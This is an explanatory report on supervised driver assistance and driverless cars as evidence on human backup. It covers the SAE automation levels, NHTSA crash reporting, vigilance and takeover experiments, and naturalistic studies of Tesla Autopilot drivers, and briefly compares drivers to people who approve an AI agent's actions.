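# Supervised driver assistance and driverless cars as evidence on human backup

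## Driver assistance, driverless cars and the human who backs them up

Driving automation does part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle, and it has reached the public in two main forms. Many new cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver supervises, and in several American cities passengers can ride in taxis with nobody at the controls. The driver of a supervised car is the human backup, whose job is to notice when the automation errs and correct it in time. The robotaxi companies also started with a human backup, an employee on board, but later ran their cars without one. Cars are therefore an unusual case in which machines do the same dangerous work with and without a human backup, on public roads and with a record of the crashes.

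### The levels of driving automation

The standard vocabulary comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. An early SAE summary table, *Automated Driving*, separates the levels by who steers and controls the speed, who monitors the road, and who must take over when the system cannot continue.

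| Level | Official name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Person and system share the work | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
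| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, everywhere | System | System |

The important boundary for the human backup is between Levels 2 and 3. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted the SAE levels in its crash-reporting rules. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the driver of a Level 2 car "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task", even while the system steers and brakes. A Level 3 driver may stop watching but must be ready to take back control when the system requests it. The occupants of a Level 4 car are passengers.

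Level 3 and Level 4 automation works only within an operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), meaning the places, speeds, weather and times in which the maker allows the system to drive. A Level 4 car that reaches the edge of its domain may still need a person to drive the rest of the way, but if nobody responds, it stops safely on its own. A Level 3 car may need its driver to take over to keep it safe. Level 5 automation has no such limits, and no Level 5 car exists yet.

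A driving automation level describes a feature rather than a whole vehicle, because the feature may be off or unavailable at any given moment, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out. The level also doesn't indicate whether a person is on board. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system (its term for Levels 3 to 5) if the developer intends it to become one, whether or not an employee sits at the wheel. A Level 4 robotaxi system is therefore still Level 4 when it is tested with a driver on board.

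### One product at each level

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Tesla released it in the Netherlands, FSD's first European market, in April 2026. Drivers there remain liable for crashes, according to Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu*. In December 2026 Tesla's Chinese website began listing a related package as "coming soon". Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China* reported that Tesla told buyers to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel. In the United States, NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency has since raised the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The case covers 3.2 million cars, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up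 investigation*. Level 2 systems are now ordinary equipment. In China, 70 percent of new passenger cars had one in 2026, according to Global Times' *MIIT to outline standards for auto designing, R&D verification* (2026).

Mercedes-Benz and BMW, by contrast, have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes offered its Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first only in dense traffic at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The American version was more restricted. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the 2026 S-Class. BMW left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series, blaming weak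 demand, but is still developing it, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

Reports disagree on whether Mercedes has given up on Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* took remarks by the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, to mean that it will go straight to Level 4, some time after 2030. Auto.cz reads the same remarks as a change of priorities. That reading is better supported, because Mercedes said earlier in 2026 that it was working on a Level 3 successor for speeds of up to 130 km/h. The cars with current Level 3 approval are in China. The government there approved two sedans in December 2025, and one of them, a BAIC Arcfox, is allowed to drive itself at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*.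 Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reported that a second batch of approvals was under way in October 2026.

Mercedes now focuses on a Level 2 system that handles intersections, traffic lights and lane changes in cities, none of which Drive Pilot attempted. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that selected owners in California were due to get it in December 2026. A maker can offer automation on far more roads if the driver stays responsible for catching its failures, but the driver then has more situations to watch for.

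Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the best-documented Level 4 service. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, put Waymo's driverless travel from 2021 to 2024 at about 50 million miles. In July 2026 NHTSA cleared Waymo's competitor Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

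### Who the human backup is

The term "human in the loop" covers several quite different jobs.

The owner of a Level 2 car sits behind the wheel, sees the road and can steer or brake at any moment. The owner often has to initiate the takeover, the return to human control, because a Level 2 system may give no warning before it errs. The time available runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the crash. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand and act travels more than 50 metres in that time. Land Line reported that NHTSA found FSD alerted drivers only just before impact in the Tesla crashes under investigation. The owner also has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. IIHS names two hazards, fatigue from monotonous supervision and too much trust in the technology. Psychologists call the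 gradual decline in people's ability to detect problems during such monitoring the vigilance decrement.

A Level 3 driver has the same seat and controls as a Level 2 driver but may be reading when the system issues a request to take over. SAE International defined that request as a notice that the person should "promptly" begin or resume driving, without specifying a number of seconds. The Level 3 driver gets a warning, which the Level 2 driver may not, but has to work out from scratch what the traffic is doing.

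A safety driver is an employee who sits at the controls of a test vehicle or robotaxi. Safety drivers can see and do much the same things as the owner, and must act about as quickly. Because they are employees, the company can train them, limit their shifts, forbid telephones and film them at work. But watching is their whole job, for hours at a time, and it gets duller as engineers fix the system's faults.

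A safety monitor is also an employee on board, but may only be able to stop the car. The monitor sees the same road, perhaps from the passenger seat, and has the same few seconds to react. Stopping helps when the car is about to hit something ahead, but does little when the danger comes from behind or the car is already stopped somewhere it should not be.

A remote assistant works from an office and sees what the car's cameras send over a mobile connection. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. This help suits a car that has stopped at a confusing road closure and can wait, but it cannot prevent a collision one second away. Remote driving is a separate job in which an employee steers, brakes and accelerates the car from a distance, so any delay in the connection adds to the reaction time.

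"Driverless" operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", means that no human on board can control the vehicle, though people may still be involved from outside. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a public docket on new guidance that covers remote assistance, Mondaq reported. That month the agency also warned developers about driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. Many such failures involve no collision, so they are not counted in crash rates.

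### Crashes, miles and the benchmark

Most national evidence on these vehicles in the United States is collected under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads if a Level 2 or higher system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for the handover between person and machine and for confusion about which of them was driving. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user. For Levels 3 to 5, the five-day deadline also applies to any crash after which a vehicle needed towing, and certain lesser crashes go into a monthly report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to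 the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA called the order an early-warning mechanism for defects, declined to add fleet mileage to it, and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation.

Crash counts mean little without the missing mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA expects about 3,704 five-day reports a year for Level 2 systems and 2,810 for Levels 3 to 5. These figures don't show which kind of system is safer, because the first comes from a very large number of private cars and the second from a much smaller number of automated vehicles, many of which are on the road all day.

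Researchers compare an automated fleet's crash rate with a human benchmark, the crash rate of ordinary drivers. The benchmark has to come from similar roads and count the same kind of crash. IIHS used about 222 billion miles of human driving in the places and years in which Waymo operated. Because ordinary drivers report only about half of all crashes, the institute kept only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It counted a crash that set off an air bag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

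### Three comparisons

Researchers can use rates and a benchmark to compare supervised automation with ordinary driving, driverless cars with ordinary driving, and one operator's cars with and without a human on board. Writers often treat a result from one comparison as if it settled another, but a little algebra shows why it does not.

Let *m* be the rate at which the automation would crash if left alone, and *c* the share of those crashes that the human backup prevents. Let *e* be the rate of new crashes that the backup causes, for instance by grabbing the wheel when nothing was wrong, and *h* the crash rate of ordinary drivers. A driverless car crashes at the rate *m*, and a supervised car at *m*(1 − *c*) + *e*.

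Comparing supervised automation with ordinary driving means comparing *m*(1 − *c*) + *e* with *h*. A car buyer or a regulator of Level 2 systems wants to know whether the person and the machine together do better than the person alone. A good result could come from excellent automation with an inattentive driver or from poor automation with a very attentive one.

Comparing driverless cars with ordinary driving compares *m* with *h*. This is relevant to whether a city should allow robotaxis, but it doesn't measure the value of a human backup because it leaves out *c*. A driverless car could crash less than the average motorist and still crash more than the same car would with a good safety driver.

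Only the comparison of one operator's cars with and without a human on board isolates the backup's effect. The difference between the two rates is *mc* − *e*, so the human makes the car safer only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. Suppose the automation alone would crash 10 times in a million miles, and the backup prevents 80 percent of those crashes and causes 0.5. The supervised rate is then 2.5. If better software cuts the automation's rate to 1, and the backup, who seldom has anything to do, prevents only 40 percent of crashes and still causes 0.5, the supervised rate is 1.1, slightly worse than without a backup. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same human could prevent many crashes early in a system's development and be useless later.

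Subtracting the Level 2 result from the robotaxi result does not isolate the value of the human backup, because *m* differs between the two. A private Level 2 car and a Waymo have different sensors, software and operating domains. Comparing a company's driverless miles with its supervised miles is more direct, but the company removes the human where and when it believes the system is ready, so the driverless miles may be easier or have newer software. The data are also limited. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision. Calculating crash rates would require the miles driven in each condition, which federal rules do not oblige companies to disclose.

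### Agents that must ask first

An approval-gated agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as changing files or sending messages, but must get a person's consent before some or all of its actions. The person who approves or refuses is a human backup, whose job is to catch occasional errors in work that is usually right. People who judge such agents look to the driving record because it covers millions of miles with and without a human backup, and because companies had to report the serious crashes. The analogy is imperfect because a car keeps moving while its driver decides what to do, whereas a gated agent waits for an answer.

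## Experiments on watching automation and taking over from it

Psychologists were studying people who watch machines long before cars could steer themselves. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple test. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, one a second, and at rare, irregular moments it jumped twice as far. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour than during it, even though the jumps themselves had not changed.

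This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a paper on tired drivers, quotes Mackworth's definition of it as a "deterioration in human performance resulting from adverse working conditions". Later researchers have attributed it to long watches, dull work, rare signals and badly designed displays, among other things. A driver supervising a Level 2 car on an empty motorway faces at least the first three.

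### Bainbridge's argument and automation complacency

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who had studied operators in industrial control rooms, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave to the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. Two duties usually remain, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Hardly anyone can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also take over badly, because manual skill fades without use and because somebody who hasn't been controlling a process has no up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Better automation can therefore produce a worse human backup, since an operator who seldom intervenes gets less practice and has less reason to look.

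Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applies her argument to cars and cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which pooled 18 studies from aviation and process control. In those studies, more automation improved routine work but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something went wrong.

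Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the related problem of automation complacency in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacent operators check an automated system less because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs mostly when other tasks compete for people's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

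Complacency and the vigilance decrement can both cause a driver to miss a hazard. A complacent driver might answer messages because the car has kept its lane for a month, while a driver suffering a vigilance decrement might watch the road for forty minutes and then miss a hazard. A camera that detects when a driver looks away can catch the complacent driver but not the one who is still watching the road.

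### Too much work or too little

Researchers disagree about why people get worse at watching over time. Some think watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it (the overload account). Others think it demands so little that the mind wanders (the underload account). In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) apply the underload account to driving. They argue that motorway driving in a partly automated car is monotonous and leaves the driver with very little to do, which makes the driver less able to respond to a threat.

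The overload and underload accounts imply nearly opposite remedies. If the overload account is right, drivers should do worse, and their performance should fall faster, when there is more to inspect. Rest breaks and limiting automation to easy roads should help. If the underload account is right, drivers should do worst on the emptiest roads, and giving them something relevant to do should help.

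Studies have not settled how hard drivers have to work when supervising automation. Earlier findings were mixed, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### Watching for hazards in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested Mackworth's question in a simulated car. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants looked out for hazards that automation might miss. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reported that detections fell 30 percent between the beginning and the end of the drive. Participants rated the task demanding and distressing, and had trouble staying engaged.

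The same three researchers then tested which account of the decrement was right. They put 60 licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, in a simulated car that travelled at 60 mph on a straight, foggy road. Cars waited at the intersections, and about one in nineteen was dangerous because it stuck out about 38 centimetres into the participant's lane. Participants had to press a button on the steering wheel for the dangerous cars and ignore the rest. Each car stayed in view for about a third of a second.

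Some participants passed a waiting car every two seconds and others every four. The cars alternated between left and right for some participants and appeared on a random side for others. Participants detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came more often and when the side was unpredictable. Detection fell in every group over the 40 minutes, mostly after the first ten. It fell most, by 20 percent, in the group with frequent, unpredictable cars and least, by 6 percent, in the group with infrequent, predictable ones.

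Participants may have detected fewer dangerous cars because they had become worse at telling them from safe ones, or only because they had become more reluctant to press the button. Reluctance was plausible because dangerous cars had been almost twice as common in the practice drive, so participants may have started out too ready to respond. To separate the two explanations, the researchers also counted false alarms, which fell as well. Their analysis showed that participants had become both more reluctant to respond and worse at telling the cars apart. The drop in dangerous cars after the practice drive could explain the reluctance, but not why participants had become worse at telling the cars apart.

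The three researchers concluded that overload causes the decrement. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), Greenlee said of drivers staying alert, "This research clearly shows that is not happening," and added that the problem gets worse with time. The evidence for overload is weaker than the evidence for the decrement itself. Under almost any explanation, people would miss more when they have more to inspect. If overload were the cause, their performance should also decline more steeply, but the differences in decline between the groups were not statistically significant, perhaps because each group had only 15 people. The experiment also didn't include a really dull drive. Even the slow group had to judge 15 cars a minute, far more than a driver would on an empty motorway at night, so underload could still explain any decrement there.

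The results of an earlier experiment seem to conflict with this. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had participants look away from the road to do side tasks of various lengths. Participants then saw a road scene and pressed a hand-held button as soon as they spotted a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how fast they detected imminent hazards. The researchers suggested that a danger directly ahead captures attention automatically.

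The results are compatible, because a hazard straight in front of a driver who has just looked up is much easier to notice than a few centimetres of bonnet in fog. But pressing a button only shows that the participant has seen something, whereas the driver of a real car also has to conclude that the automation won't deal with it.

### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues tested that last step with real cars. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on driving automation, and each supervised a Volvo XC90 on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at about 70 km/h for half an hour and drove almost faultlessly. Then the vehicle ahead swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable car. The participant had glimpsed the obstacle on a bend about 14 seconds earlier, and had about three seconds to act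 after the swerve.

| Participants | Instructions | Reminders during the drive | What happened at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Short request to supervise | None | 6 steered away; the car braked by itself for everyone |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 hit it |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the system's limits | To look at the road | 7 hit it |
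| 30 | Half-hour class on the system's limits | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit it |

Without reminders, attention dropped sharply within half an hour. Eleven of the 30 participants in the first row took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one did so for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the car stopped, a researcher asked this participant to press the brake, but the participant pressed the accelerator.

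Reminders largely kept participants' eyes on the road. When a participant looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, a message appeared on the instrument display, and longer or repeated lapses brought stronger warnings. Nobody in the second group looked away for longer than eight seconds. Even so, 21 of the 76 people (28 percent) whose car did not brake for the obstacle hit it. Participants had learned in the class that the system would not detect objects on the road, and had watched a video of such a case. Neither the class nor holding the wheel prevented the crashes. Seven of the nine people who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel.

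Trust was the clearest difference between those who crashed and those who did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the crashers in the last three groups rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average and the others at 3.8. Several crashers explained that the car had driven well so far. Most crashers in the last two groups realised too late that they had to act, because they had been waiting for the car to do so. Participants gave the ratings after the event, so some may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. But trust also explains why some people watched the obstacle approach and did nothing.

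Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers crashed mainly because they had the wrong expectation, not because they failed to look. In the last five seconds before the obstacle, however, 38 percent of the crashers in the last two groups glanced away from the road, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the obstacle, so looking away still contributed to some crashes. But in the group that had read the manual, all five crashers kept their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds.

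The human backup prevented 72 percent of crashes here (*c* in the earlier algebra), since every car would have hit the obstacle if nobody had intervened. That figure applies to one kind of obstacle with three seconds' notice. *c* could be much higher for a slow drift on a wide road, but in the one drift the researchers tried, 6 of 16 participants did not intervene when the car wandered into the next lane 15 minutes into the drive. The experience did little to prepare the group for the bag 15 minutes later, which 5 of the 16 hit.

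The study had no group that drove the same route by hand, so it cannot show how many attentive ordinary drivers would have hit the bag. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants met hazards both while driving by hand and while supervising a hands-off Level 2 system, by day and after dark. With automation on, they made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. The time at which they first looked at a hazard differed significantly in only one event, and the researchers suspected that this result was due to chance. Most people driving by hand acted before a hazard became urgent, but with automation on they saw it in time and did less about it.

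### The steps of a takeover

The Level 2 drivers on the test track had to notice the danger themselves. A Level 3 driver should get a takeover request, but a lot still has to happen before they are driving safely.

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the car reaches a lane closure it cannot handle. The driver has to notice the warning chime, look up at the road, and work out that the lane is closed, how fast the car is going and whether anything is coming up alongside. The driver then decides whether to brake or change lanes, puts the phone down, moves hands and feet to the controls, and acts. Afterwards the driver has to stabilise the car, which may mean straightening out of a sharp swerve or easing off the brake before the car behind runs into it.

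These steps can overlap, and a driver can do them in a bad order. A driver who grabs the wheel before looking in the mirror has acted quickly but doesn't know whether the next lane is free. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) write in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* that moving the arms from a side task to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the request.

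Most experiments measure takeover time from the request to take over, or from when the danger becomes visible, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. A common threshold is two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. By this measure, a driver who jerks the wheel two degrees in a panic has taken over, even if they are not yet driving well.

Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that a fast takeover is a good one. In some of the experiments they reviewed, drivers who had little time or were mentally busy responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too sharply. Researchers can measure takeover quality by how close the car came to a collision or how hard it accelerated sideways. But Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, found no standard set of measures,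 so results on quality are harder to combine than results on time.

### Seconds and metres

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Some experiments tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times in all, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 91 metres before a driver with that takeover time acts.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks differed. In one experiment, participants only had to brake at a bright red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took almost 20 seconds on average. People with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take control, so a long takeover time often means only that the driver saw no need to hurry.

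The time budget, the interval between the warning and the point at which the car would hit something or reach its limit, therefore affects how long drivers take to respond. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, as reported by Zhang and colleagues, gave average takeover times for the four most common budgets. The distances below are calculated for a car at 120 km/h with a stationary obstacle at the end of the budget. A car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 79 metres to stop from that speed.

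| Time budget | Average takeover time | Distance left when the driver first acts | Room to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 62 metres | No |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 65 metres | No |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 110 metres | Yes, with 31 metres to spare |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 132 metres | Yes, with 53 metres to spare |

The extra second in the second row gains only three metres, because drivers use almost all of it. With three or four seconds, the average driver has to steer around the obstacle, which requires a free lane and some idea of whether it is free. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes full braking from the first touch of the pedal.

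Holding a phone or tablet can remove the margin. In experiments that compared conditions directly, a handheld device lengthened the average takeover by 1.33 seconds, or 44 metres at this speed. That leaves 66 of the 110 metres in the six-second row, which is not enough to stop. A visual task on a mounted screen added only 0.29 seconds. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested that. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all if an urgent takeover is possible.

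Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments on Level 3 driving to examine the quality of takeovers as well as their timing. They found that side tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that demanded the same mental resources as driving. Watching a film would be an example, since it occupies the eyes. They found only weak evidence that a shorter time budget impairs the takeover. This seems at odds with the figures above, but drivers with less time also respond faster, which partly makes up for the shorter warning.

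Nobody has established how many seconds of warning a driver needs to take over safely. Zhang and colleagues discuss one review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and another that considered ten seconds adequate. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in ten seconds, so it would have to detect the problem from that far away. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review of 100 articles, describes a trade-off in which too little time endangers the driver and too much reduces alertness.

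Average takeover time is the wrong basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot support conclusions about how likely a crash is, and they give the example of a driver asleep at the wheel.

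### Warnings, reminders and practice

Alerts help people take over sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons, drivers who received a takeover request responded about 0.6 seconds faster than drivers who had to notice the situation themselves. A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard, and drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, although this comparison rests on five or fewer studies.

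A later meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found a much larger effect from alerts. It covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 systems and reports that alerts cut takeover time by 65 percent and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, cut it by 15 percent. The 0.6-second reduction that Zhang and colleagues found is only about a fifth of the average takeover time in their data, but it comes from comparing conditions within the same experiment, so differences between experiments are less likely to distort it. The two analyses also disagree about traffic, which slowed takeovers in one and was associated with faster takeovers in the other. The safest conclusion is that an audible alert helps, by an amount that depends on the situation.

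More elaborate messages have helped less. Weaver and DeLucia found that the systems tested so far for giving drivers useful information during the takeover did not affect performance. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts indicating the direction of the hazard did not make the average takeover faster, though they say such alerts might improve its quality.

An alert of this kind only works if the car detects that it needs help. A Level 2 system may not, so designers have also tried to keep the driver attentive throughout, as with the reminders on the Volvo test track. Another attempt follows from the underload account, in which a bored driver needs more to do. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes an experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity to test whether messages during partly automated driving keep them attentive.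 The researchers report only that the messages may help. If they do, that would support the underload account, at least on monotonous roads, but improved brain signals don't establish that drivers would avoid more obstacles.

Knowing when the automation is about to fail may be more useful than general alertness. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 participants to recognise one kind of failure in advance and then exposed them to both predictable and unpredictable failures. When they could see a failure coming, they changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. The study is small, but it suggests why the Volvo class helped less than one might expect. The class gave people a list of things the system could not detect, whereas DeGuzman's participants learned to recognise a particular situation in which they would have to act.

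Practice has a similar effect. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons took over about one second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request. Both gains are hard to reproduce on the road. A reliable system gives its driver few real failures to practise on, as Bainbridge argued.

### Whether simulators exaggerate failure

A sceptic might say that these experiments make people look worse than they are. Nobody can die in a simulator, the researchers stage the faults, and participants who trust them may see no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Nearly all of their 129 experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. They think people may respond more slowly when they perceive little risk, so response times may be different on the road even if the direction of an effect is the same.

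The Volvo experiments are open to the same criticism, even though they used a real car. The inflatable car did not look like a real one, a safety driver was on board, and the track had no other traffic. Some participants said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five people in the second group who hit the bag said they had decided not to intervene. A few of the 21 participants who crashed might well have braked if the obstacle had been a child.

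The crudest simulators do not consistently produce the slowest takeovers, though they should if artificiality were the main cause of the delay. Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers averaged 2.67 seconds in low-fidelity simulators and 2.57 seconds in the most realistic ones, including real cars. Realism did not help to predict takeover time once they had allowed for other differences. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in low-fidelity simulators, perhaps partly because young students are overrepresented in them. Even so, these comparisons provide no evidence that unrealistic simulators make drivers look worse, but they can't rule out that every simulator differs from a real emergency.

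Experiments also make the job easier. Greenlee and colleagues took away participants' phones and watches in their second study and told them exactly what kind of hazard to look for. The Volvo participants had two researchers in the car with them. In 92 of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many had already practised. Participants generally spent less than an hour with the automation. An owner may use it daily for months, which is long enough to build up trust and habits that researchers can study only by recording people in their own cars.

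The faults also come unrealistically often. Participants in Greenlee and colleagues' second study met a dangerous car at least every 75 seconds on average, and the Volvo obstacle appeared after half an hour. A good Level 2 system may go for weeks without a dangerous error. Rare signals are harder to catch, so drivers on real roads could fail to correct a larger share of errors than participants in the laboratory, although fear of a real crash would reduce that share. Experiments cannot determine which effect is larger.

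## What drivers do on real roads when the car is driving

Researchers have to record people on ordinary trips to see how they use Level 2 systems once the novelty has worn off. In a naturalistic driving study, they fit a car with cameras that film the driver and the road ahead, save data from the car's computers, and let people make their usual trips without staging any hazards. Analysts later review the video and note where drivers looked, where their hands were, and whether they were eating, talking on the phone or reading.

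Much of this evidence comes from the Advanced Vehicle Technology study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT researchers have filmed owners in their own cars and lent cars to other volunteers for a month. Their papers appear to conflict on whether drivers stay attentive.

### Drivers who were ready for trouble

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, reports the most reassuring result. The drivers they recorded used Autopilot, a Tesla Level 2 system older than FSD, for 34.8 percent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that the driver had in every case.

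Fridman and colleagues called this "functional vigilance". The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* explains that the term covers both noticing the signals that matter and choosing when and where to switch from driving by hand to supervising Autopilot. Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, *MIT Study*, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of the tricky situations and responded quickly once it had developed in another 4.5 percent. The rest were categorized as "other". One participant commented under the summary that many of the disengagements happened because Autopilot handled the crest of a rise badly.

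The perfect score in 8,729 situations does not rule out occasional failures. Rei gives the total distance as 323,384 miles, so Autopilot was on for about 112,500. Even if the situations were independent, zero failures over that distance would be compatible with a true rate as high as one failure every 37,500 miles. They were not independent, because a small group of people produced them. Consumer Watchdog reported that the fleet consisted of 22 cars and 34 owners at an earlier stage of the project.

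A bigger problem is that the researchers searched only the moments when Autopilot disengaged, which is usually when a driver has noticed something. If a driver was looking at a phone while the car drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed on and the episode never entered the sample. The study therefore shows that drivers who took over did so in time, but not how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

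The Drive's reviewer, Edward Niedermeyer, objected mainly to the sample. The project recruited owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, some of them full of Tesla enthusiasts and shareholders who might drive carefully to make the product look good. Niedermeyer was not a neutral critic, and disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. But he reported that Fridman and colleagues had themselves warned that participants were tech-savvy, that none were teenagers, and that habits might worsen over a longer period.

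### Where drivers look

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, measured glances instead of responses in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*. They analysed 290 occasions when a driver switched Autopilot off on a highway without an emergency. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than with it off. The most frequent and longest of these glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard and were unrelated to driving. Of those, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds, the time a car at 70 mph takes to travel about 63 metres.

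Drivers did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer between glances, according to the paper's conclusion, as quoted by Electrek, a website about electric cars.

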